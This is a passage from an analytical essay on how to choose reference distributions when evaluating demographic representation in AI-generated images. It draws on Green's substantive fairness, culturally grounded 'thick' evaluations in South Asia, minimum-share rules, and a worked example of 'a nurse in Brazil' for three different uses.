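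Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, doubts that a better formula is the way to achieve fairness. The title refers to the mathematical result that, except in special cases, a decision rule can't satisfy several common fairness criteria at once. Green proposes "substantive algorithmic fairness", which means starting from social hierarchies and institutions and considering when a formal criterion is appropriate at all. Green mainly applies this to pretrial reform, where the formal approach would be to find the fairest way to predict which defendants are a risk.

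The name of Green's approach is easy to confuse with what Richter and colleagues call substantive equality, which in their experiment meant showing the majority gender less than half the time. Green explicitly does not offer a way to write substantive equality into a mathematical model, so the approach gives no quota for generated firefighters. Someone who followed it might ask why women rarely join or stay in fire departments, and whether changing recruitment or working conditions would help more than changing pictures. That is reasonable advice for a government, but a company whose model draws firefighters still needs some rule for choosing their gender.

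### What people want from pictures of their own culture

Counting groups can also miss what matters to the people depicted. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (Qadri, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops with 37 people from India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Participants wrote prompts about their own cultures, individually judged the resulting images, and then discussed them for about four hours.

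The word "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink reports that an eye closed, and a thick one explains what the wink meant. Participants noticed factual mistakes, such as a wrongly drawn Lotus Tower, but they also looked for missing landmarks, details from the wrong region, combinations that made no social sense, and unwelcome associations, none of which a count of men and women would have recorded. In Pakistan, one participant objected that every man in the pictures had a beard.

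Participants also disagreed that diversity means the same thing everywhere. A woman in a hijab may add variety to a set of pictures from a Western country. But in pictures of "a Kashmiri woman", one participant explained, she represents the local majority, and variety would mean including Muslims without hijabs and women who aren't Muslim. Zheng and colleagues similarly note that corrective targets are complicated by groups that are a minority in a country but a majority in one of its regions, or small without being disadvantaged. A national rule that gives every small group a bonus would get these cases wrong.

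These findings matter more for choosing categories and places than for choosing between references. They suggest that an auditor should ask people in Kashmir which differences matter there before taking a list from a census. But 37 people chosen for their varied backgrounds cannot determine what share of the pictures each group should have. The participants also disagreed about whether images of Pakistan should look modern, typical or realistic. Qadri and colleagues want their method to supplement counting, and they found no objective ideal of representation that could replace a numerical target.

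### A minimum instead of a target

An evaluator might avoid choosing a target by requiring only that every group appear sometimes. One exchange in the Pakistani workshop shows the appeal of this. A participant argued that pictures of Pakistani women should show the prevailing culture, not a small minority in Western clothes. Another replied that one picture in four could show a modern woman, which doesn't depend on what share of Pakistani women dress that way.

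A minimum requires *q*(*a*) ≥ *f*<sub>a</sub> for each group *a* it covers. Many distributions satisfy it, so people who disagree about the target may still agree on the minimum. Suppose a rule requires at least 10% women and 10% men in every occupation. A model would pass if 33%, 50% or 77% of the US chief executives it generated were women, but would fail if they were all women or all men.

Even this modest rule conflicts with the workforce reference in some jobs. A set of firefighters that matched US labour statistics would fail with 8% women, although a matching set of nurses would pass with 13% men. The rule is also loose enough that a model with 11% women among its chief executives would pass, though many people would still consider it heavily skewed. Raising the minimum to 40% would catch that model, but would amount to requiring approximate parity.

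A minimum share over many images doesn't guarantee that each user sees the group. If a model shows a modern woman in a quarter of its pictures and draws each picture independently, about 32% of sets of four will include none. To have a 95% chance of appearing in a set of 20 independent pictures, a group needs a share of about 14%. Eight groups can't all have 14%, because the total would exceed 100%. A service could still guarantee that all eight groups appear by planning the 20 pictures together, even though some groups' shares would be below 14%.

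A general preference for variety has similar limits. Zheng and colleagues point out that, even without a reference distribution, counting the categories that appear or measuring how concentrated the output is can reveal that something is missing. These measures don't establish whose absence matters. They also note that requiring a minimum level of representation would rank the same models differently than measuring distance from a reference distribution, and that it would need its own argument for why falling below the minimum is unfair.

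### "A nurse in Brazil" for three uses

The reference distribution depends on the use, as the prompt "a nurse in Brazil" shows. Women are 50.8% of Brazil's residents in the population estimates that Zheng and colleagues use. By the census categories for colour or race, 45.4% of residents are *parda* (brown or mixed), 43.5% white, 10.2% black, 0.6% Indigenous and 0.4% *amarela* (of East Asian descent). Women's share of the nursing workforce is assumed here to be 85%, only for illustration.

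| | Workforce report | Children's book | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Show who works as a nurse | Show the society that children live in | Reach parents in Indigenous villages |
| Whose representation counts | Working nurses | Residents of Brazil | The intended audience |
| Weight | Equal for each nurse | Equal for each resident | Equal for each member of the audience |
| Data | Labour statistics | Census | Local population records |
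| Women | 85% (assumed) | 50.8% | About half |
| Indigenous people | Their share of nurses | 0.6% | Nearly all |

Readers of the workforce report will take the pictures as evidence about nurses, so the pictures' stated purpose is to match the workforce, and the objection to counting job-holders no longer applies. In a set of 20 pictures, 17 would show women. The author would still have to decide whether "nurse" includes nursing technicians, because adding them could change the demographic shares.

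The children's book is closest to the use that Zheng and colleagues had in mind. It isn't meant to show who actually works as a nurse, and its publisher may want any child in Brazil to be able to imagine becoming one. If every resident counts equally, about ten of the 20 pictures would show women, and about nine of the nurses would be *parda*, nine white and two black. The chance that at least one would be Indigenous is only 11%. A publisher who wants Indigenous children to find someone like themselves would have to stop weighting residents equally or set a minimum number of Indigenous nurses.

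But most children's books have only one nurse, and one nurse cannot match any of these percentages. The publisher could instead count all the characters in the book, or all the nurses in a series. The evaluator therefore has to decide what to count before deciding whether to compare it with the census. If the book were set in a hospital in 1950, the workforce of that time might be the better reference.

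For the advertisement, suppose a health ministry wants Indigenous parents to bring their children for vaccination. The relevant population is now the audience, so nearly all the nurses shown might be Indigenous, even though only 0.6% of Brazilians are. This assumes that people respond better to nurses who resemble them, which the ministry could test before printing the posters. If it found that parents trust the nurses they already know, the staff of the local clinics would be the better reference.

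An advertisement to recruit more men into nursing would need different premises again. The ministry would be trying to change the workforce, so it couldn't use workforce or census figures to decide how many men to show. It might try posters with 30%, 50% and 80% men and compare the applications. The most successful poster would justify its share of men for that campaign, but it would be weak evidence of what a model should draw for a stranger who types the same prompt.

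The model receives the same four words in every case. Sometimes the rest of the conversation shows what the picture is for, and when it doesn't, the service could ask the user. An auditor who tests only the prompt by itself has to state which use the test assumes, and a model could fail that test and still give most of its users suitable pictures.
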